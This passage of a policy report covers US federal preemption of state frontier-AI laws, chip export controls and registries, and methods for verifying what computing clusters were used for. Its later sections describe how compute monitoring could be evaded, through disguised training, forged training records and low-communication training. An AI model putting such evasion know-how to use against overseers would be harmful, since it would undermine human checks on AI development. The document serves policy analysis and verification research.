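| Version | State laws at risk | Duration | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration challenges in court or penalises through funding | While the order stands | Goes ahead unless a court blocks it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Three years | Probably frozen; federal audits replace it |
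| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Disclosure, auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk | No end date | Displaced; federal audits replace it |
| November 2026 proposals | None that are stronger than federal law | Not applicable | Continues, possibly alongside federal audits |

If the June draft had become law on 1 January 2027, Illinois would have lost the audits due in 2028 and 2029. Large developers would have had to hire a federally licensed auditor by the start of 2028, but the draft's audit section (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. The federal audits could therefore have ended on 1 January 2030, when Illinois would have regained the power to require its own.

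Under the July text, federal audits would permanently replace the Illinois ones but cover a slightly different set of companies. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million of AI spending over three years needs an audit in Illinois, but would no longer need one under the federal bill because its spending is below the bill's $1 billion threshold. A developer with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion of such spending does not need an Illinois audit but would need a federal one.

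The July clause is less likely to preempt state rules that are further from catastrophic risk. California's A.B. 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Bullock thought the June draft would almost certainly preempt A.B. 2013. The July clause covers training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk, so A.B. 2013 would survive, as would California's law on marking AI-generated content.

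### One rulebook or several

According to MeriTalk, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, warned in June that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China overtake the United States. A company that has to follow many different laws needs more lawyers, and may apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, even though voters in the other states had no say in it.

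State laws on frontier models hardly differ yet. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that New York's RAISE Act aligns directly with California's law. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois's law will require no significant new spending for more than a year from developers that already comply in those two states. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, since frontier developers operate in those states anyway. Compliance costs could grow if ten more states each wrote their own audit rules. State laws on hiring, chatbots and discrimination already vary much more, and companies complain about them the most. The July clause would leave most of those laws in place, so it would save companies the least money there.

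Federal expertise is a better reason for national rules. Bullock points out that Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to write standards for AI. New York gives its regulator some rulemaking power, but that regulator mainly supervises banks and insurers and would have to assess the precautions of software companies in California. The Commerce Department could do this better if Congress paid for the staff.

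Some opponents of state AI laws argue that the Constitution already limits them. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, contend that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. In their view, proposals like those in California and New York risk imposing costs on other states that far outweigh the local benefits. This argument has been harder to win in court since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever they are raised. No federal law preempted the ban, so the challengers had to rely on the Constitution alone. Companies that want to avoid state AI laws therefore have good reason to seek an act of Congress.

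Supporters of state laws see them as experiments and a backstop. Congress has already drawn on the experiments. Bullock notes that the June draft copied parts of S.B. 53 almost word for word, and the July bill replaced California's 15-day deadline for incident reports with the 72 hours that New York and Illinois had chosen. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Some Republicans also dislike preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast, part of Trump's MAGA movement joined Democrats in opposing his December order.

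Bullock was less worried about preemption of existing state laws than about preemption of those that states might pass between 2027 and 2029, as models become more dangerous. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. Pritzker, quoted in the Springfield Business Journal, blamed the delay in Washington on politicians "captive to special interests". Whatever the reason, a Congress that took this long to write its first frontier law may not update it quickly, and preemption would stop states from acting in the meantime.

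A federal agency can also fail to act after Congress passes a law. Under the July bill, state attorneys general could sue developers that broke the federal rules, but they couldn't write rules the Under Secretary had neglected. If the Under Secretary never licensed any assessors, the largest developers would have nobody to hire, and no state could require a substitute. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, praised the bill in *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready. That would be an easy change, and its only effect on developers would be that their existing state duties ended later.

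Illinois has another way to avoid duplicate work: its emergency agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as substantially equivalent, and a developer that follows the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's. If the federal standard later became weaker, Illinois could presumably withdraw the designation. This approach would give companies much of the benefit of a single rulebook while keeping state law as a backstop, but they would have to trust each state to recognise federal rules promptly. It also gives legislators who mainly want preemption less reason to vote for a federal regulator, which is the political risk in the November proposals.

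### How the European Union divides the work

The EU has gone further towards central control than any of the American bills. Only the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, enforces the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build with those models, including hiring and lending systems. If a German bank used an American model to assess loan applicants, the AI Office would deal with the model's developer and a German authority with the bank. A national authority that can't get the information it needs about a model can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

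The Act also generally bars member states from adding restrictions on AI systems in the areas it covers, unless it expressly allows them. The July FRONTIER Act would have drawn a similar line between models and uses, but only for catastrophic risk. Europe has also had the kind of gap that worries supporters of American state laws. Developers' duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, and national authorities could not do so in its place.

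## Counting chips and watching data centres

Federal and state officials mostly learn that a frontier model exists because its developer reports it. Chips give them a second source that does not depend on the developer's honesty. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, such as data and algorithms. Sellers can withhold chips, but nobody can take back a published algorithm. Officials can also count chips and read their speed from the specifications. Tens of thousands of chips in one place need as much electricity as a town, which makes them hard to hide.

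Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in use outside China, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. By comparison, each type of goods under the main nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

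### The chips behind a training run

An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

The table divides that among clusters of different sizes and assumes that each chip, with its share of the server, draws 1.4 kilowatts.

| Chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Power |
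|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 42 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 675,000 | 4 days | 945 megawatts |

A university with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to finish the run, so regulators can leave it out of a tracking system without missing a frontier training run. The site in the bottom row has about as much power as the largest AI data centre operating in 2026. Clusters lose some efficiency as they grow, but newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so a site that size could plausibly finish the run within a week or so. A quarterly report might reach the regulator long after the run had ended. Officials would do better to know in advance who owns the large sites and who rents them.

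### From the factory to the cloud customer

A chip usually passes from the factory to a company that builds servers, then to a data centre, whose owner may rent the chip to somebody else. Governments have proposed controls at each step, but most controls in force apply only to exports.

| Control | What it records | Who holds the record | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Buyer, destination and intended use | Commerce Department | Law |
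| Chip registry | Each chip's identity and owner | A public registry | Idea |
| Location check | Whether an exported chip is where it should be | Depends on the method Commerce chooses | Bill |
| Know-your-customer duty on cloud companies | Customer's name, internet address, owners and place of use | Cloud company | Expired bill; partly law for data centres abroad |
| Report on large clusters | Location and owner of the site | AI regulator | Expired bill |
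| Licence for remote use | Large-scale supply of compute to Chinese companies | Data centre and Commerce Department | Law since 19 November 2026 |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the export licences. In January 2026, it stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began deciding case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

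ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists some of what an exporter must file to get one of these licences. The exporter must show that the computing power going to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received, and describe how the Chinese buyer will keep military users from renting the chips. It must also list any intended cloud customers in certain countries, including China.

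A chip sold to a data centre in Texas generates no such file. This is a serious gap for a safety regulator, because many of the largest clusters are American. The gap also weakens the export controls. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of the restricted chips that reach China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*).

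Belfield proposes filling the gap with a registry that gives every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier. Records of each change of hands and random audits would follow later. Selling a chip would then work rather like selling a car. Manufacturers already give their products serial numbers, so the new requirement would be to report resales, losses and scrapping.

A registry needs inspectors because owners could lie to it, but the inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a company registers 10,000 chips in one building and secretly sells 1% of them. An inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random has a 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. The inspector must choose the sample on the day of the inspection and read each chip's identity electronically, since a label is easy to move.

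### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a House bill, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including on-site audits and checks over the internet (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

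A trusted server can check a chip's location over the internet by timing its reply. The server sends a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. It therefore can't be in China, because even the island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres away.

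A late answer proves much less, since the network may be congested or the owner may have disconnected the chip for repairs. Officials would have to follow up on chips that repeatedly answered late or not at all. A thief who extracted the secret key could also answer from a different machine. And the check would not detect a Chinese company using the chip in Kuala Lumpur over the internet.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which could follow a known schedule. An operator with notice could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Commerce could choose to make random visits, but the bill does not require them.

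Location checks are closer to becoming law than a registry is. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The text released five days later would place new duties on businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). It includes language from three bills, one of which is the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so including the chip provisions in it improves their chances of becoming law, though they could still change.

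### Customers and large clusters

Congress has also considered a tracking system for AI safety rather than export control. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and a bipartisan group of four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with $50 million and a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary. The bill expired two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

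Anyone who owned a large data centre would have had to report its location and the owner's name to the office. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud companies would have had to learn each foreign customer's name, internet address, ultimate owners and place of use, keep the records, and report customers who might threaten national security. Breaking any of these rules would have carried a fine of up to $1 million a day.

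The data-centre threshold was too high to work well. The bill took it from President Biden's 2023 order, which set it at a peak of 10^20 operations a second, with fast connections between the machines. An H100 peaks at about 10^15, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold, or half that if officials count the chip's faster, less precise arithmetic. A cluster of 30,000 would have gone unreported either way, even though it can train a model above the bill's own 10^26 threshold in 96 days. Its developer would still have had to submit test results before release, but cluster reports are most useful when a developer fails to do that.

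The customer checks applied only to foreign customers, and the bill treated any company organised under American law as a US person. A Chinese company could therefore have avoided the checks by setting up a subsidiary in Delaware. The Commerce Department had proposed its own identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024, but did not finish that rule before the administration changed.

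### The November 2026 rule on remote use

The first American controls, in October 2022, depended only on a chip's destination, so Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. A year later the government extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever those companies operated.

The Biden administration then issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used the confusion to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the bureau stated that the requirement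 was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

That guidance did not cover a data centre that a Malaysian company owned and rented to a Chinese one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, covers such arrangements. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know that it will supply a significant volume of compute to companies from the embargoed countries.

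"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on that many chips would take more than ten years. The rule therefore covers a lot of ordinary commercial computing as well as frontier training, but the low threshold makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small rentals. Sites that share work over a network are counted together towards the threshold.

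The rule still applies after a chip is first sold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre which bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later switches to Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

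Exporters now also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these five countries if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

An exporter's liability often depends on what it knows. American export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as "knowledge", and a company can't avoid liability by deliberately not asking. But a chain of shell companies can hide who the customer is, and officials in Washington have few ways to check the tenant list of a data centre in Johor. The bureau requires exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership, which is effectively a know-your-customer rule for one set of customers.

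The rule also does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can lawfully build a data centre there and use it from abroad. According to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, the defence bill would require Commerce to introduce a licence for remote access to AI chips. Whether that requirement covers data centres in the United States will depend on how Congress and Commerce define it.

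The commercial effect was quick. By 5 December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of the delayed business may resume once data centres obtain licences, so the final loss could be much smaller.

### Measuring capacity from outside

Researchers already track compute, though they have no legal power to demand information. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These estimates come largely from chip makers' sales figures, which are easier to find than the chips themselves.

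Epoch tracks individual sites by combining satellite images with permits and company statements. A large data centre needs rows of cooling machines outdoors or on its roof. Analysts count these machines and measure their fans to work out how much heat they can remove, then use that to estimate how much power the computers can use. In September 2026 Epoch put the largest operating site, xAI's Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts for the computing equipment alone.

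Estimating the number of chips from a site's power requires an assumption about how much power each chip uses. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 946 megawatts would run about 675,000 chips, but at 2 kilowatts, which is closer to what some newer models use, it would run 473,000. The images do not show which chip model is inside, who is renting the chips, or whether they are being used to train an AI model or to answer customers' questions.

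Outside observers can still catch a false or incomplete record. In 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 gas turbines at its first site in Memphis. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, photographed 35 turbines from the air, and its thermal images showed heat coming from 33 of them. Regulators could similarly compare a company's chip reports with its electricity supply. The method works best for giant sites, because a site with 30,000 chips drawing 42 megawatts can look like an ordinary data centre from above.

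Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, written for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The width of that range matters because 10,000 H100s in one cluster would take more than nine months to perform 10^26 FLOP, while 140,000 would take three weeks.

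Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a larger figure, writing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts each, that would be 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. The figure seems to cover several years, so it may not contradict the estimate for 2024.

Part of their public evidence is that China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. They acknowledge that much of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

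The price of the servers is stronger evidence. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than most ordinary servers and about right for one with eight advanced AI chips. SemiAnalysis uses such figures to estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. But an average price cannot establish which chips are inside or whether their owner had a licence. SemiAnalysis calls these public statistics "infallible", which is too strong, and the private data behind the 1.5 gigawatts is part of what it sells.

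Criminal cases give a minimum estimate of chip smuggling. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Nobody outside the trade can say how much higher the true total is. A registry with random inspections would narrow the range of estimates far more than additional trade statistics would.

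### Secrecy and ordinary customers

Developers regard their computing capacity as a trade secret because it reveals how soon they could train a better model. Anybody can already buy satellite photographs of their largest sites, but a registry would also list owners, tenants and smaller sites, which would interest competitors and foreign spies. The 2024 Senate bill would have required procedures to protect this information. Limiting how much is collected would also help. Belfield describes anonymised usage reports that could let an auditor check whether randomly chosen chips were busy without learning what they computed.

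Ordinary cloud customers have more reason to worry than the developers do. The 2024 bill set no minimum size for its know-your-customer checks and defined cloud services to include storage and basic processing. Read literally, it would have made an American company identify a foreign student who rented space for a website. Identifying someone who rents eight H100s for a weekend does almost nothing for AI safety, because that person uses about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 180,000 of a frontier training run.

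Sastry, Heim and colleagues favour using compute for governance, but they also warn about privacy and recommend excluding small-scale computing. The November rule shows that a size threshold is practical. A domestic rule could begin at 1,000 chips, which would exempt nearly every individual and most universities. Customers might split an order among several accounts to stay below the threshold, so cloud companies would need to add up the chips used across accounts with the same owner. Banks do similar work to detect money laundering, at considerable expense and with many false alarms.

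### Power over supply, and its cost

Whoever decides who can have chips also decides who can compete in AI. The November rule gives American cloud companies an advantage in five countries, because their local rivals need licences for chips that the Americans can import after filing reports. Washington also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules. The process was unusual too, because the bureau said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to Stan.

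Nvidia has similar power without any public process. The company reportedly told overseas cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The test is also weak, because a provider with 100,000 chips could rent almost half of them to Chinese customers and pass, while a small provider with one Chinese customer might fail.

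A registry need not give anyone this much control. If owners only have to report purchases, officials learn who has the chips but can't refuse the sale. Belfield would let governments deny large concentrations of chips to companies that reject oversight. That would give companies a strong incentive to comply, but the Fable order makes it plausible that an administration would withhold chips from a company it dislikes. Congress could require reporting first and decide separately whether owning chips should require permission. The defence bill would move slightly towards shared control by giving Congress some power over exports of advanced chips.

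Reporting would cost little compared with the hardware. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, a cluster of 30,000 chips costs $900 million, so spending $1 million a year on records and inspections would add about 0.1% of that annually. Lost sales could cost far more. Foreign buyers may avoid chips that an American company or official can locate. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had such back doors, but a law requiring location checks would make similar assurances harder to give.

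Millions of chips are already in use, and a registry that began in 2027 would start without them. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, which is Epoch's figure, then after one year the chips sold before the registry opened would make up about 40% of all the computing power ever sold. That share would fall to 16% after two years and 6% after three. But a hidden cluster of 30,000 older chips could still train a model above 10^26 FLOP. Governments could reduce that risk by also making owners register large existing clusters, which are the easiest to find because of their power supply.

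Chinese-made chips are harder to track. Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese company SMIC manufactures, and neither company needs an American licence to sell them in China. These chips have been slower and scarcer than Nvidia's best, but the more of them China makes, the less of its computing power the United States can track through a registry or export licences.

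## Checking what a computing cluster was used for

With a good registry, an inspector knows that a company keeps 30,000 AI chips in a particular building. Those chips could have spent the past three months answering customers' questions, training the model that the company declared, or training a larger one that it didn't, and they would look the same afterwards in each case. To enforce a limit on training, the inspector has to find out whether the cluster trained a model larger than declared or did other work that the rules forbid.

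*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into three parts. Inspectors need to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that the known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Chip tracking helps with the third part, but the first two need evidence from inside or near the cluster.

A first check is to compare the declared computation with the site's power use. A declared run of 10^26 FLOP should keep 30,000 H100s busy for about 96 days. If the site drew full power for 150 days, its chips could have performed nearly 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the declared run leaves over a third of that unexplained. The rest may be failed runs or ordinary customer traffic, but power bills alone aren't enough to tell which.

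### Snapshots, training records and recomputation

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, proposes the best-known scheme for checking what a computing cluster was used for. The scheme has five steps.

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software (firmware) pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip or a trusted server keeps a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that no other set of weights would produce.
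2. The developer keeps a training record, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from the registry, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce the training record that led to those weights.
4. The inspector chooses a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
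5. If the record holds up, the inspector can work out how large the run was and what data it used, and compare that with the rules.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original and would not give a clear answer, because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic add up until two repetitions diverge. Over a few steps, the differences stay small. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the integrity of training, relies on this, since a short stretch of training is reproducible apart from rounding when the starting weights and the order of the data are fixed.

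### The chance of catching a false record

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses some of them for a year to train a model past a legal limit. Snapshots from before the model passes the limit are not evidence of a violation, so only the computation beyond it counts, which is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. Shavit assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second continuously. At that rate, the run needs about 4,000 chips, or 4% of the total.

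Each chip saves a snapshot every 10 days on average, so it has a 95% chance of holding at least one from any 30-day period. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.8% chance of holding evidence. If inspectors examine 60 chips over the year, the chance that at least one exposes the run is:

1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 90%

That is very little work for a company with 100,000 chips. At a more realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the run would occupy about 10,000 chips, and 23 inspections would be enough. Fast runs are easy to catch too. A site with 675,000 such chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in four days, and only a third of the chips would save a snapshot in that time. Because all the chips would take part in the run, checking six would give a 91% chance of finding at least one snapshot.

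Small runs are much harder to catch. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, among 10 million faster chips, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's computing power unless the minimum size of run to be caught rises as well.

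The developer could also hand over a false training record for a chip that the inspector has found. Suppose the record has 10,000 segments, 5% of them are false, and recomputing a false segment always exposes it. An inspector who recomputes 60 random segments has a 95% chance of catching the developer. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, recomputing that many segments would take 1,000 H100s 17 days. If only 1% of the segments were false, the inspector would have to recompute 300 segments for the same chance, which would take the same chips 87 days.

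Shavit's scheme makes the doubtful assumption that recomputation always exposes a false segment. The scheme builds on an earlier method called proof of learning, and Shavit acknowledged that other researchers had already forged records that passed that method's original test. Nobody had a replacement with proven security. Inspectors have one advantage, because the developer must commit to its record without knowing which tests they will run.

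*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents working software similar to the scheme, intended for checking claims in research papers. The software fingerprints the weights at every update and replays randomly chosen updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times the memory. If the same slowdown held for frontier models, it would add about $27 million to a run with $140 million in chip costs. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than 20%. The fast version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a protected piece of software on its own machines, which is a strong assumption when the developer is a government.

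### Recognising training from outside

During training, a cluster's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. The chips draw more power while they process a batch of data and less while they exchange results, and in a large run this cycle repeats about once a second. Power use is more irregular when the chips are answering customers' questions.

Several researchers have tested whether software can distinguish the two. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar sensor but trained the software only on permitted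 work, so that it would flag anything else. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

| Test | Where it measures | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside nine types of chip | 98.2% of workloads classified correctly | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | 97% of recordings classified correctly | At least 98% caught, with an added rule |
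| Kimpson | Power cable of one chip | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged | All 188 hidden episodes caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre meter | At least 96% of five-minute periods caught | At least 87% of runs caught within a day |

These are good results for methods this new. Disguising training also slowed it by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. The most effective disguise against the data-centre meter needed roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result in small-scale training.

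But none of these teams monitored a real frontier cluster. In a test on one chip running a very small model, Kimpson's system caught hidden training in a median of three seconds and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for many chips raising the alarm together. The system also learned from a recording of permitted work, and if inspectors can't trust that recording, the system can fail without warning. The data-centre meter detects a regular cycle, which some other industrial-scale computing also has.

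Even a perfect detector would show only that a cluster was training something. That is enough if the cluster is allowed only to run models for customers. If its owner may train up to a limit, the inspector already knows that training is happening and still has to measure how much.

Network traffic is another way to spot training, because the machines in a large run constantly exchange updates. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) used a four-chip cluster and measured about 1 gigabyte a second between two machines during training and about 10 kilobytes a second during inference. They suggest a cap of 1 megabyte a second, which would let the machines serve customers but make large training runs impractically slow. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes a second, and loading a model briefly exceeded the cap.

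*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network tap that stores hashes of everything entering and leaving a data centre, so that an auditor can later ask for the matching data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system in which taps supply the evidence and inspectors recompute samples of the work. Taps on a site's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's total cost, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, but tapping connections inside the cluster is harder because much more data flows there. The engineering is at an early stage. *Fides*, an open-source test system, reports that the hardware firm Amodo Design counted only four of 17 necessary workstreams as active.

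### Secure chips, inspectors and whistleblowers

Modern AI chips can already reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, and some can prove to a remote computer which software they are running. Baker and colleagues think such security features could eventually give the smallest margin of error of any verification method. But this would require chips that reliably log their own work, and insecure chips already in use might need replacing. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that engineers have mostly not examined the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on.

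An owner with unlimited time alone with a chip can probably defeat its protections, so Shavit also wanted physical inspections. Inspectors could visit the site or have selected chips sent to a neutral laboratory. Arms control has long used inspections, but inspectors who find no logs learn little beyond the number of chips. A proposal from Uppsala University (2026) would let unusual readings trigger a visit automatically, because states have historically avoided formally challenging a country with a powerful patron. Inspections abroad would also need a body to send the inspectors.

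Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 50 people know and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 78%. Colleagues influence each other, so the real chance could be much lower. It will also fall if AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people need to know. Interviews with staff have the same weakness.

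### Where the methods struggle

Several sites can share one training run, and newer training methods need much less communication between sites. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, one such method cut traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their cap still worked against it, but they regard further reductions in communication as the main threat to their approach. Shavit proposes sampling all owners' chips as one pool, which works for very large runs but takes far more inspections for smaller ones.

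Training and inference also increasingly overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time on inference, producing answers that the software then uses to adjust the weights. Shavit suggested making developers commit to their training data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the data don't exist until the model produces them. The difficulty has grown because reinforcement learning now takes a much larger share of training compute than it once did.

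Developers won't show their weights and code to an inspector who might leak them. Shavit proposed a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would load its record there, the inspector's tests would run, and only the results would leave. An essay in Lawfare expresses more optimism about cryptography that proves a result without revealing the data behind it. Such proofs are currently slow to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per training update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 500 billion would need up to 14 hours per update, compared with perhaps ten seconds in normal training.

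Either side may still distrust a shared cluster because of who built it. An American inspector might suspect a hidden flaw in a Chinese chip, and a Chinese developer might suspect the same of an American sensor. Cankaya's system has each side recompute the samples on computers it trusts, then cross-checks the results. Sensors outside the chip are also attractive because the inspector can own them and keep them sealed.

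A domestic regulator has an easier job than a treaty inspector. It can demand records, question employees under oath and prosecute a company for lying, so moderately reliable measurements may be enough to deter cheating. A treaty inspector has to rely mainly on technical evidence when the government being inspected controls the data centre, the courts and the staff.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

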